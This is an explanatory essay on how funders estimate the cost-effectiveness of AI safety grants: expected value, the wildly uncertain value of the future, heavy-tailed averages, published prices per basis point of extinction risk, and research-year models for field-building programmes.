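# How cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety handle very large and uncertain value

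## What a cost-effectiveness estimate for AI safety multiplies together

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, up to and including human extinction. Foundations and individual donors pay for much of it, and some of them choose between proposals by estimating how much good each would do per dollar. These cost-effectiveness estimates have the same form as estimates for vaccines or bed nets, but they differ in one factor, the value of what is at stake. An AI safety grant slightly reduces the chance of losing humanity's whole future, and plausible figures for what that future is worth differ by dozens of orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

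### The four factors

The calculation uses four numbers: the cost of the work, the chance that it succeeds, the change in risk if it does, and the value of what that change saves.

good done per dollar = chance of success × change in risk × value of the future ÷ cost

Everything before the division sign is an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, although 100 is not one of the possible results. Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out in the period considered. Existential risk also includes other permanent losses of most future value, such as a dictatorship that never ends. A single grant changes these risks very little, so researchers measure the change in basis points. One basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, or 1 chance in 10,000.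 Value is usually measured in life-years, where one life-year is one year of life for one person. The value of the future is the total number of future life-years that would be lost if humanity died out now.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in medicine. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) works through a grant for a trial of atorvastatin, a cheap cholesterol drug, as an extra treatment for tuberculosis. The foundation's staff projected 5.5 million patients, assumed that 60% would take the drug, and guessed that it would cut their death rate by 0.6 percentage points. That would prevent about 19,900 deaths a year. At 27 years of healthy life per death prevented and $100,000 per year of healthy life, bringing the drug into use one year sooner is worth $54 billion. Multiplying by a 40% chance that the trials succeed and dividing by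 $7 million in costs gives roughly $3,000 of value per dollar. More than a year after making the grant, the staff thought a 30% chance of success and a three-year speed-up were better estimates. They could revise their figures because clinics and trials provide data on patient numbers and death rates.

*My cost effectiveness unit*, an essay by a researcher who advises donors, applies the same method to AI, with some inputs that the author offers only as placeholders. One example is a $50 million super PAC, a US political fund that spends on elections. If a US government that handled AI safety superbly forever would cut the chance of an AI takeover by 30 percentage points, and the super PAC is worth 0.1% of that, then the super PAC lowers the risk by 0.03 percentage points, or 3 basis points. If the chance of takeover is 40%, removing one percentage point raises the chance of avoiding it from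 60% to 61%, which makes the expected value of the future 1.67% larger. Removing three basis points makes it 0.05% larger. There are no clinic or register data that could correct the 0.1% or the 30 points.

Two adjustments matter in practice. The first is to estimate the effect of the next dollar rather than the average dollar, because a grantmaker is deciding about the next one. In another of the essay's cases, AI safety nonprofits spend $1 billion a year and improve the expected future by 2%, but an extra $10 million increases that effect by only a thousandth, because the best people and projects already have money. The average dollar therefore does ten times as much as the next one. The second adjustment is to count only the funded work's share of the credit for the benefits. When Open Philanthropy estimated the value of a cheaper test for lead in paint, its staff gave the test's development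 10% of the credit and the rest to the regulators and advocates who would use it.

Multiplying uncertain factors makes the result more uncertain. If each of four independent factors has a 50% chance of being within a factor of 1.3 of the estimator's best guess, their product has a 50% chance of being within a factor of about 1.7. On those figures, *My cost effectiveness unit* calculates that a grant that looks 2.1 times as good as a rival has a 75% chance of being better. That much uncertainty is manageable. The value of the future is far more uncertain, but it cancels out when comparing two grants that save the same thing.

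### Four example grants

Four invented grants, which serve purely as illustrations, show what the last factor does. Each costs $10 million.

- The research grant lowers extinction risk by 1 in 100,000 (0.1 basis point). It has no chance of backfire, meaning that it cannot raise the risk it aims to lower.
- The campaign grant has a 50% chance of lowering extinction risk by 1 basis point and a 50% chance of raising it by 0.6. The net reduction is 2 in 100,000.
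- The quality grant does nothing for survival. It raises by 1 in 100,000 the chance that humanity gets a future ten times as valuable as the ordinary surviving one.
- The near-term grant saves 100,000 life-years within 20 years, almost certainly, and does not affect extinction risk.

The research grant costs $100 million per basis point, and published figures range from well below that to well above it. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, discusses a less favourable case, in which spending $1 billion on aligning AI gives a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

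Two figures for the value of the future show the problem. The short value is 3.2 × 10^11 life-years, which is 8 billion people times 40 years. The long value is 10^32 life-years. It assumes a population far larger than today's, since a population of 8 billion lasting a billion years would produce only 8 × 10^18 life-years.

At the short value, the research grant is worth 1/100,000 of 3.2 × 10^11 life-years, or 3.2 million. The campaign grant is worth twice that, 6.4 million, which is the average of an equally likely gain of 32 million and loss of 19.2 million. The quality grant is worth nothing, because its benefit comes after the 40 years end. At the long value, the quality grant is worth 1/100,000 of the life-years in nine extra futures (ten minus the one that survival brings anyway).

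| Grant | Expected life-years at the short value | Expected life-years at the long value |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 3.2 million | 10^27 |
| Campaign | 6.4 million | 2 × 10^27 |
| Quality | 0 | 9 × 10^27 |
| Near-term | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Moving from the short value to the long value changes the ranking of the grants as well as the size of the estimates. The quality grant goes from last place to first, and the near-term grant drops from third to last. At the short value, the research grant is worth 32 times as much as the near-term grant, a lead that a few pessimistic assumptions could erase. At the long value, it is worth 10^22 times as much, and no realistic doubt about the grant itself would close the gap. The campaign grant is worth exactly twice as much as the research grant in both columns, because both grants save the same future.

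These averages don't show how lopsided the outcomes are. In 99,999 cases out of 100,000 the research grant makes no difference to whether humanity survives, and its entire expected value comes from the one remaining case. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare extreme values account for much of the average.

### Who makes the estimates, and for what

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025 and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a long-standing aim that an extra dollar should do about as much good in any one of its funds as in any other. Applying that rule across causes requires an exchange rate between reducing extinction risk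 by a basis point and preventing a death from malaria, and the short and long values give rates about twenty orders of magnitude apart.

Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and runs its own AI fund. On its *Grantmaking* page, it describes itself as risk-neutral, which in decision theory means ranking options by expected value alone. For each grant, its staff ask how cost-effective it is, what would happen without it and what harm it might do, and they attach numerical predictions to their recommendations.

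The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its evaluators specify how much good additional money would do as each applicant's grant grows, and Tallinn decides how much to defer to each evaluator. Evaluators can score applicants against one another without assigning a value to the future. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants.

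The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, more than 820 since 2017 for a total of just under $35 million. Its managers are now shutting it down and explain why in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. A new Transformative AI Fund takes over much of its scope. EA Funds, the parent of both, expects most of the new fund's grants to return little or nothing and an occasional large success to make up for them, which implies a heavy-tailed distribution of returns.

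Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has the most explicit model of the five. In May 2026 it launched a Cross-Cause Fund that splits donations between funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, including Longview's AI fund (Rethink Priorities, 2026). The organisation's *Methodology* describes running thousands to millions of simulations per fund to produce a range of possible results rather than a single figure. The model assumes a budget of $200 million, but the first distribution was a little over $700,000, so the most explicit estimates have so far guided very little of the money. NunoSempere (2026) argues in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an essay written some years before its publication, that grant evaluators more often rely on expert intuition and an unstated bar.

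That essay separates two decisions that donors tend to confuse. A donor choosing between malaria nets and AI safety has to put a value on the people whom averting a catastrophe would save, while a donor choosing between two AI safety grants needs to know which one reduces risk more per dollar. NunoSempere compares confusing them to paying $6,000 for headphones because they are worth that much to the buyer, when excellent ones cost less than $500.

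### Why nobody can measure the result

Researchers can test malaria nets by giving them to some villages before others and comparing death rates. A similar test of averted extinction would need several copies of the world, each with a different strategy, as NunoSempere points out. Suppose extinction risk is 10% and a research grant lowers it to 9.999%. Any one world would probably survive with or without the grant. Detecting the difference by the usual standards of medical trials (a 5% rate of false alarms and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) would take about 14 billion worlds with the grant and another 14 billion without it.

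Funders can measure intermediate outcomes by comparing applicants who just made it into a training fellowship with those who just missed, or by checking whether lobbying gets laws passed. Most interventions against existential risk offer too few cases for even this, and someone still has to judge how many basis points of risk reduction a published paper or a passed law is worth. One approach is to guess the chance of success at each step from grant to outcome. NunoSempere warns that people who push this far enough may stop trusting their own numbers, and for technical AI safety research prefers to work down from a guess that the whole AI safety community has reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, a 200-fold range. Asking more people may not help. In a reply to *My cost effectiveness unit*, a reader describes an experiment in which six researchers compared pieces of research in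 pairs. Their preferences were inconsistent, and they disagreed widely with one another.

Evidence can narrow some of these guesses over time, but it will not settle whether a funder should use the short value or the long one. Several methods keep the largest figures from dominating the estimate. The simplest leaves out the value of the future and ranks grants by basis points per dollar. Truncation gives no weight, or rapidly declining weight, to outcomes beyond a chosen date or percentile. A related rule ignores any outcome whose probability falls below a threshold, however good the outcome. Bounded utility measures value on a scale that approaches a ceiling, so past some point a vastly larger future counts as only slightly better. On a log scale, every tenfold increase in value adds the same amount. A funder can also adjust extreme estimates toward a skeptical prior, which is a belief about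 typical cost-effectiveness held before seeing the estimate. Penalties for failure and harm lower the scores of grants that will probably achieve nothing or that might backfire, as the campaign grant might. A funder can also split its budget between worldviews, which are sets of moral weights, time weights and attitudes to risk, and spend each share on the grants that score best under that worldview.

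## Why the value of the future has no stable average

Researchers estimate the value of the future by multiplying a length of time by a number of people, and their figures for both differ by many orders of magnitude. If a funder averages the estimates because it cannot tell which is right, the result depends almost entirely on the most extreme possibilities, which also have the least evidence behind them.

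### Where the large figures come from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known early estimate in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which calculates how many lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around the Milky Way, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once, and humanity would lose more than 10^13 lives for every second of delay. Bostrom's higher figure assumes simulated minds instead of biological people. A computer using all of a star's resources might perform 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer, so the supercluster could run 10^38 minds, which is fifteen orders of magnitude more than the number of biological people.

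Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The same paper also gives a value similar to the short value, assuming that only people already alive count and that none of them will live long enough to benefit from space settlement. On those assumptions, Bostrom put the loss from extinction at about 40 years of life for each of 6 billion people, and called reducing the risk "a very important but not completely dominating concern".

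In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom estimated the number of future lives without assuming space travel. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2023), sets out the arithmetic. One billion people living on Earth for a billion years make 10^18 life-years, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Lowering extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives.

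Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, compare six scenarios, with and without digital minds.

| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, digital minds | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, digital minds | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
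| Milky Way, digital minds | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

The average depends mostly on the largest scenario that a person takes at all seriously. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives to the average, whereas a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves it. Greaves and MacAskill use 10^24 lives as their main estimate and describe it as a minimum. For the true average to be that low, the chance of a future with 10^45 lives would have to be below 1 in 10^21. They also use estimates of 10^18 and 10^14, because they accept that readers may not want the whole argument to depend on tiny chances of speculative futures.

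Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI safety depends heavily on which estimate of the future's size they use. They assume a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI, which is cautious because expert estimates tend to fall between 1% and 10%. They judge that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove 1% of that risk, lowering the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. Each $100 then does as much good as saving a trillion lives on their main estimate of the future's size, a million on the middle one and 100 on the lowest, against 0.025 lives for malaria nets. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports the AI inputs, but the difference of ten orders of magnitude between the highest and lowest results comes entirely from the estimates of the future's size.

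### Duration and speed of expansion

In 2023 Rethink Priorities released a model for comparing spending on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Its researchers found that two inputs mattered more than any others: how long humanity's descendants last, and how fast they spread through space. The reason is geometric. If settlers leave Earth in every direction at a constant speed, the region they occupy after a given time is a sphere, and the number of stars inside it grows with the cube of its radius. Adding up the value of every year until extinction brings in one more factor of time:

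total value ∝ speed³ × duration⁴

Doubling the speed multiplies the total by 8, doubling the duration multiplies it by 16, and doubling the value of each life only doubles it.

Neither of the two important inputs is known to within a factor of a thousand. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney 2023) gives examples of speed ranging from 0.000057 of the speed of light, at which Voyager 1 is leaving the Solar System, to a published argument that probes could exceed 0.9. The faster speed is about 16,000 times the slower one. Because the volume of space reached in a given time grows with the cube of speed, the volumes differ by a factor of about 4 trillion. Rethink Priorities found that allowing for fast expansion produced an extremely high average, "practically no matter how unlikely it is".

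### A model in which the large figure disappears

All these totals assume that humanity survives long enough to reach them. Ord (2014) presented a simple model in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* in which the value of reducing risk is "large, but not overwhelming". Thorstad developed the model in *High risk, low reward*.

Suppose that every century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. Surviving the present century secures v now and a chance at all the later centuries, which together are worth v/r. Now suppose that a grant cuts this century's risk by a fraction X and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by X × r, so the gain is

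X × r × v/r = Xv

The value of the grant doesn't depend on r, because a higher r gives the grant more risk to remove but also shortens the future that the grant saves. Even a grant that removed all of this century's risk would gain only one century's worth of value.

The four example grants have absolute effects on risk (such as a 1-in-100,000 reduction, rather than a percentage of the existing risk), so the gain from each is the reduction multiplied by v/r. A population of 8 billion gives v = 8 × 10^11 life-years. If r is 20%, v/r is 4 × 10^12 life-years, only about twelve times the short value. The research grant is then worth 40 million life-years, or 400 times as much as the near-term grant, compared with 10^22 times as much at the long value.

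Thorstad tested whether more generous assumptions would restore the large figure. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, a 10% cut in this century's risk gains 4.5v when r is 20% and nearly 50,000v when r is 0.2%. Pessimism about risk therefore lowers the value of reducing it. If every century has the same value, even a 10% cut in the risk in every century gains only 0.56v when r is 20%.

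In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad applies this reasoning to the published estimates. Bostrom's scenario of a billion years on Earth spans ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of surviving them all, the risk per century must stay below about 2 in a million. The surveys and authors Thorstad cites put this century's risk at 15% to 20% or more. With a constant 20% risk per century, the estimate for a Milky Way settled by biological humans falls from 10^36 lives to 4 × 10^25. That is still enormous, but only because Thorstad makes the generous assumption that the population is spread evenly over time, with the galaxy full from the first century.

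Population forecasts reduce the figure further. Thorstad cites work by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Thirty billion lives of a hundred years each make 3 × 10^12 life-years, again about ten times the short value. Forecasts of fertility over centuries are very uncertain, and these leave out digital minds.

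### The time of perils

The large figure returns if the risk falls. Many people who think that the present danger is high also think that it is temporary, a view usually traced to the astronomer Carl Sagan and known as the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose that the risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops permanently to a much lower level. The gain from cutting this century's risk by a fraction X is then approximately

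X × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v ÷ later risk

plus a remainder smaller than Xv. The factor (1 − r)^(N − 1) is the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period. Thorstad calculates the gain from a 10% cut when r is 20%:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
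| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

With constant risk, the same cut gains 0.1v. For the future to be extremely valuable, the dangerous period therefore has to be short and the later risk very low. Safety alone cannot produce that value, since a population fixed at 8 billion would need a risk below 1 in 10^20 per century, so much of it has to come from growth. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, Clatterbuck (2024) describes a set of scenarios in which a time of perils combined with cubic growth makes the future 110 million times as valuable as constant risk and no growth. Rethink Priorities' overview of that research, *Causes and uncertainty*, concludes that the value of reducing risk is astronomical only "under a select few assumptions".

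Several arguments suggest that the future will be safer. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser. In the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, richer societies spend more on safety because further consumption adds less and less to their welfare. Settling many planets would also put some people out of reach of any single disaster. Thorstad replies that new technology created the present danger and that later technology will probably be more powerful. Aschenbrenner's model also attributes risk to consumption, whereas pessimists worry mostly about technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. *High risk, low reward* sets aside the argument most relevant to AI safety grants, that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period by giving control to something able to manage the remaining risks.

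Tarsney examines how low the later risk has to be by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. Public health work yields 10,000 healthy life-years, the same rate as the near-term grant. Work to prevent existential catastrophe raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion, a deliberately low figure that Tarsney derives from the share of the world's labour that $1 million can buy. Tarsney assumes that settlers then spread at a tenth of the speed of light until some later event cancels the difference that the grant made. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of the paper says that Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events", and the main example is later extinction.

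Existential risk work comes out ahead if the later risk is below 0.0135% a year, or about 1.3% per century. Thorstad reran the calculation with settlers who spend a thousand years building up each new planet before moving on. This cuts the speed of expansion to a twentieth and lowers the threshold to about 0.15% per century. In the formula for total value, a twentieth of the speed means 8,000 times fewer stars, but value grows with the fourth power of duration, so a risk about 9.5 times lower makes up the loss.

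Nobody knows the later risk, so a risk-neutral funder has to average over the possibilities, and averaging favours the large figure. Suppose there is a 99% chance that risk stays at 20% per century forever and a 1% chance that it drops to 1 in a million after this century. Surviving this century is worth 5v in the first case and a million v in the second. The average is about 10,000v, nearly all of it from the 1% chance. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* objects on these grounds that one must be almost certain that risk will never fall to nearly zero in order to cancel the large figure. A commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* draws the same lesson from the economist Martin Weitzman's work on discount rates, in which the lowest plausible rate determines the average over long periods. A reply in the same discussion is that Weitzman never justified averaging in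 that way. Tarsney accepts the averaging but notes that, on some plausible views of the world, the case for long-term work then depends on "minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs".

### How the average escapes the modeller's range

The problem gets worse when an estimator replaces a few scenarios with a smooth curve. A common choice for quantities that range over many orders of magnitude is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Its mean is always above its median:

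mean = median × 10^(1.15 × s²)

Here s is the standard deviation measured in orders of magnitude. For most inputs, the gap between the mean and the median is small. For example, if someone is 90% sure that a figure lies within a factor of ten of their median estimate, s is 0.61 and the mean is 2.7 times the median.

Now suppose that an estimator is 90% sure that the value of the future lies between 10^10 and 10^50 life-years. The median is 10^30 and s is 12.2. Squaring s and multiplying by 1.15 gives 170, and adding this to the median's exponent of 30 gives a mean of about 10^200, even though the estimator was 95% sure that the value was below 10^50. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Under the estimator's own distribution, the chance that the value reaches the mean is less than 1 in 10^44. Most of the mean comes from futures worth around 10^370 life-years,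 which the estimator surely never considered. Raising the top of the interval from 10^50 to 10^60, a change that no evidence could rule out, increases the median by five orders of magnitude and the mean by about a hundred.

A Pareto distribution may have no finite mean. The chance of exceeding a value falls as a power of that value, and the size of that power, called the exponent, determines whether the mean is finite. With an exponent of 2, a value ten times as large is a hundred times less likely to be exceeded, and the mean is finite. With an exponent of 1, it is only ten times less likely, so each order of magnitude adds the same amount to the mean and the total grows without limit. With an exponent below 1, each order of magnitude adds more than the one before.

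An ordinary-looking guess about risk is enough to produce such a distribution. In the constant-risk model, surviving this century is worth v/r, where r is the later risk per century. If r is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is below 1 in 1,000, which would make the value exceed 1,000v. The value follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, so its average is infinite, even though the model gives a finite value for any known risk above zero.

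How much this matters in practice depends on growth. If the universe becomes uninhabitable after ten trillion years and each century is worth the same, the average is only about 26v, because making the time limit ten times longer adds only a fixed amount to the average. If value instead rises with the cube of time throughout, the average is above 10^32 v. A physical limit makes the average finite in both cases, but with expansion into space, the average depends largely on which limit the estimator chooses.

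### A simulation that would not settle

Rethink Priorities ran into these problems with its 2023 model. Users give a range for each input, and the program draws 150,000 random combinations, calculates the result of each, and averages the results. It also draws the project's outcome at random. In most draws the project makes no difference, because no catastrophe was coming or the project failed to stop one. In a few it saves humanity, and in a few it causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened.

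When the researchers extended the future beyond the default limit of 1,000 years, the average swung between positive and negative from one run to the next and settled only after billions of draws. They took this as evidence that nobody can predict what a single project will achieve, but not that its expected value is unknowable.

The example grants show why 150,000 draws are too few. The research grant saves humanity in 1 case in 100,000, so a run contains about 1.5 rescues on average, and 22% of runs contain none. The campaign grant averages about 7.5 rescues and 4.5 extinctions per run. If every future were worth the same, the campaign grant would look harmful in roughly one run in six, because extinctions would outnumber rescues. But when the values of futures differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, the most valuable future drawn outweighs all the others combined, and the sign of the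 average depends on whether that future was saved or lost. It is lost in 4.5 cases out of 12, so the campaign grant would look harmful in more than a third of runs.

More computing power solves this only if the inputs have upper limits. With the lognormal distribution above, the average of 150,000 draws would typically be near 10^79, and the average of a billion draws near 10^95. Getting close to the true mean of 10^200 would take roughly 10^172 draws. A simulation that appears to have settled may have missed the part of the distribution that contributes most to the mean. Rethink Priorities had a milder form of this problem even in its less speculative projects, where results too rare to fit on its charts could account for a large percentage of the expected value.

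### What independent inputs hide

The program draws each input independently, but real inputs are likely to be correlated. Thorstad points out that the level of risk and the size of the future are strongly inversely related, since risky futures hold fewer people. Suppose that risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% in every century, and that each century has value v. In both cases, cutting this century's risk by a fraction X gains Xv. An estimator who averages the risk (10.05%) and the value of surviving this century (502.5v) separately and then multiplies them gets about 50Xv, which is about fifty times too high even though both averages are correct.

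Correlation can also change the sign of a result. For example, Rethink Priorities says that if projects are more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would settle space quickly, their expected value could be massively negative. It knew of no strong evidence for such a link, but said the possibility should make people hesitate to accept the model's results.

The campaign grant is worth twice as much as the research grant only if its chance of backfiring is unrelated to the size of the future at stake. Suppose that the long value and the short value are equally likely. If the chance of backfire is the same under both, the campaign grant is worth 10^27 life-years. If it backfires exactly when the long value is true and succeeds exactly when the short value is true, it is worth minus 3 × 10^27, although its chance of success is still 50%. The research grant cannot backfire and is worth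 5 × 10^26 either way.

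## Comparing grants by the risk they reduce

A funder that has already decided to spend its money on AI safety can rank grants without estimating the value of the future. It only needs to know how much risk each grant removes per dollar. The value of the future multiplies every grant's result by the same amount, so it cannot change their order.

### Why the value of the future cancels

Suppose that two grants lower the same risk. The first lowers it by d₁ and costs c₁, and the second lowers it by d₂ and costs c₂. If the future is worth V, the first grant does d₁V/c₁ of good per dollar and the second does d₂V/c₂. The ratio between them is

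(d₁V/c₁) ÷ (d₂V/c₂) = (d₁/c₁) ÷ (d₂/c₂)

and V has dropped out. This is why the campaign grant does twice as much good per dollar as the research grant at both the short value and the long value, and it would do so at any other value too.

A funder that is unsure of V gets the same ratio by comparing the grants' average values, provided that the risk reduction is unrelated to the size of the future. This condition fails if the campaign backfires mainly in worlds with long futures. When it holds, the campaign grant is better at every possible V, so the ranking holds even if the average value of the future is infinite and the ratio of averages is undefined.

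Researchers usually quote the result in dollars per basis point of extinction risk reduced, where lower is better. The campaign grant costs $50 million per basis point, half the research grant's $100 million. The quality grant and the near-term grant can't be priced this way because neither affects extinction risk.

### Published prices

The most widely used price for reducing existential risk comes from a forum question that the researcher Linch Zhang posted in November 2021, *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off*. It asked how much effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money, should pay to remove one basis point of existential risk. Zhang would fund work at about $100 million per basis point if the estimate seemed solid, and would lean towards funding at $300 million if the work could not wait. Zhang leaned against funding at $1 billion, except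 for early research, and opposed funding altogether well above $10 billion.

Zhang started from one unnamed project that people had become willing to fund over a few years without learning anything important about it. Zhang then adjusted the estimate because other grantmakers were probably less optimistic about what the project would achieve, and again because more money might arrive later. A friend of Zhang's got a slightly lower figure by dividing all the available money by all the remaining risk and assuming the next dollar would reduce risk by less than the average dollar. Zhang's proposal for a new funder, *.01% Fund*, used a target price of $100 million to $1 billion. In September 2022 Zhang added a warning that the numbers were "relatively off-the-cuff and very not robust", that other people might rely on them too heavily, and that the true price was more likely to be higher than lower.

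Other respondents reached different prices by changing the question. One was comfortable saying that $50 million of well-chosen spending could reduce risk by a basis point, but lowered the figure to $25 million after imagining taking money from existing organisations in exchange for that reduction. Another guessed that if donors lost $2 billion of a $50 billion pool, this century's risk would rise from 10% to 10.13%, or about $154 million per basis point.

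In an essay published in July 2026, NunoSempere derived prices from explicit inputs and set three thresholds. The essay is older work that SoGive, a charity evaluator, commissioned a few years earlier.

| Threshold | Inputs | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Accept eagerly | $3 billion to $15 billion of total funds; total risk of 7% to 30% over roughly a century | $5.4 million ($1.49 million to $13.2 million) |
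| Match technical safety research | Field has cut risk by 0.01% to 2%; 300 to 10,000 people; $70,000 to $150,000 each per year; 3 to 7 years | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion |
| Reject above | 10 million to 100 million workers; $20,000 to $200,000 each per year; 5 to 50 years; risk falls from 100% to zero | $3 billion ($400 million to $23 billion) |

The lowest price assumes that donors would happily spend all their money to remove all the risk, so they should readily accept any grant that offers the same rate. This price rises in proportion to the money available, and has probably risen since NunoSempere calculated it, because Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety is growing fast. The highest price assumes the largest project that humanity could plausibly organise against a threat like AI. If a grant costs more than that per basis point of risk reduced, its approach could not solve the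 problem even with the whole world working on it. NunoSempere acknowledges that a limit on civilisation's spending does not strictly bind a small donor, but treats a higher price as a sign of gross inefficiency.

The middle threshold works as a benchmark because donors can fund more technical researchers through programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, so they have little reason to pay more for the same reduction in risk elsewhere. NunoSempere's median for this research is $26.7 million per basis point, though the average is thousands of times higher because the field achieved almost nothing in some simulations. On these figures, the research and campaign grants cost far less than the ceiling and fall within or below Zhang's range, but a donor who trusted NunoSempere's median would fund more technical researchers instead.

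### What a basis point is worth and what it costs

Some published figures are much higher because they estimate the most that anyone should be willing to pay. One respondent to Zhang noted that saving a life costs about $5,000 and that 0.01% of 7 billion people is 700,000. At that price, reducing extinction risk by a basis point is worth $3.5 billion even to someone who cares little about future generations. NunoSempere's answer at the time also counted future people, discounted at 5% a year, and came to $70 billion. With 10 billion people, $10,000 for each and a discount rate of 0.01% a year, the same formula gives $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output.

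These valuations differ by a factor of almost 30,000, mostly because they use different discount rates, which determine how much of the future counts. The respondents who asked what money could buy gave answers ranging from $25 million to about $1 billion, a factor of 40.

A funder with a fixed budget should buy the cheapest basis points of risk reduction first and continue until the money runs out. The last grant it can afford sets its bar, which is the most it should pay per basis point. If the future turns out to be a million times more valuable, every grant becomes a million times more valuable, but the bar stays the same because the budget and the available grants have not changed. One participant in the discussion made this point to Zhang, saying that a funder's best rate of spending might be 3% to 5% of its endowment a year and that adding a galaxy to what is at stake would not raise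 it.

The maximum price per basis point matters to a funder that could spend the money on something else. The near-term grant buys life-years at $100 each. At the short value, reducing risk by one basis point saves 32 million life-years, so the funder should prefer AI safety to the near-term grant at any price below $3.2 billion per basis point. At the long value, the maximum is $10^30. The research grant's price per basis point is below both maximums.

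A figure from Open Philanthropy has led to confusion between the two questions. In Wiblin and Harris's 2021 interview, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the foundation, put its estimate at $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. This puzzled Zhang, because it was at least twenty times what existing grants seemed to spend for the same reduction in risk. Another participant explained that the figure came from research on responding faster to new pathogens, which the foundation had studied because it looked robust and could absorb a great deal of money. The foundation considered the estimate conservative and thought AI work was more cost-effective. It wanted a floor for the value of long-term spending to compare with global health.

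Even that comparison depends on whose lives the funder counts. At $20 billion per basis point, removing all the risk would cost $25,000 for each of the 8 billion people alive, which Zhang put at about five times the cost of saving a life with malaria nets. A funder that counts only people alive today would buy nets, but counting future generations too could change that choice.

### Research-years and other intermediate units

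Some evaluators avoid estimating risk and measure something earlier in the chain from grant to outcome. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, built the most detailed model of this kind in 2023 to compare ways of bringing people into the field. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year. One unit is a year of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability and at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs that someone has designed to fool them). For each participant, the model adds up a career of up to 60 years:

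research-years = role × ability × ∫ (time on research × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

A scientist has a role weight of 1, a professor 10, and an engineer or doctoral student 0.1. A programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* starts with a simple case. A $200,000 programme moves ten undergraduates from irrelevant topics to adversarial robustness for 58 working years, and each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research-years, so the programme produces 11.6 research-years, or 58 per $1 million. The full model also discounts later work by 20% a year, on the grounds that people who join a young field early have more influence on it.

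The companion document, *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), covers events and prizes for people who already work in machine learning. Both documents compare the programmes they cover with paying a talented researcher to study trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in an AI model.

| Programme | Cost | Research-years | Research-years per $1 million |
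|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a major conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Paying a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Paying a doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
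| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

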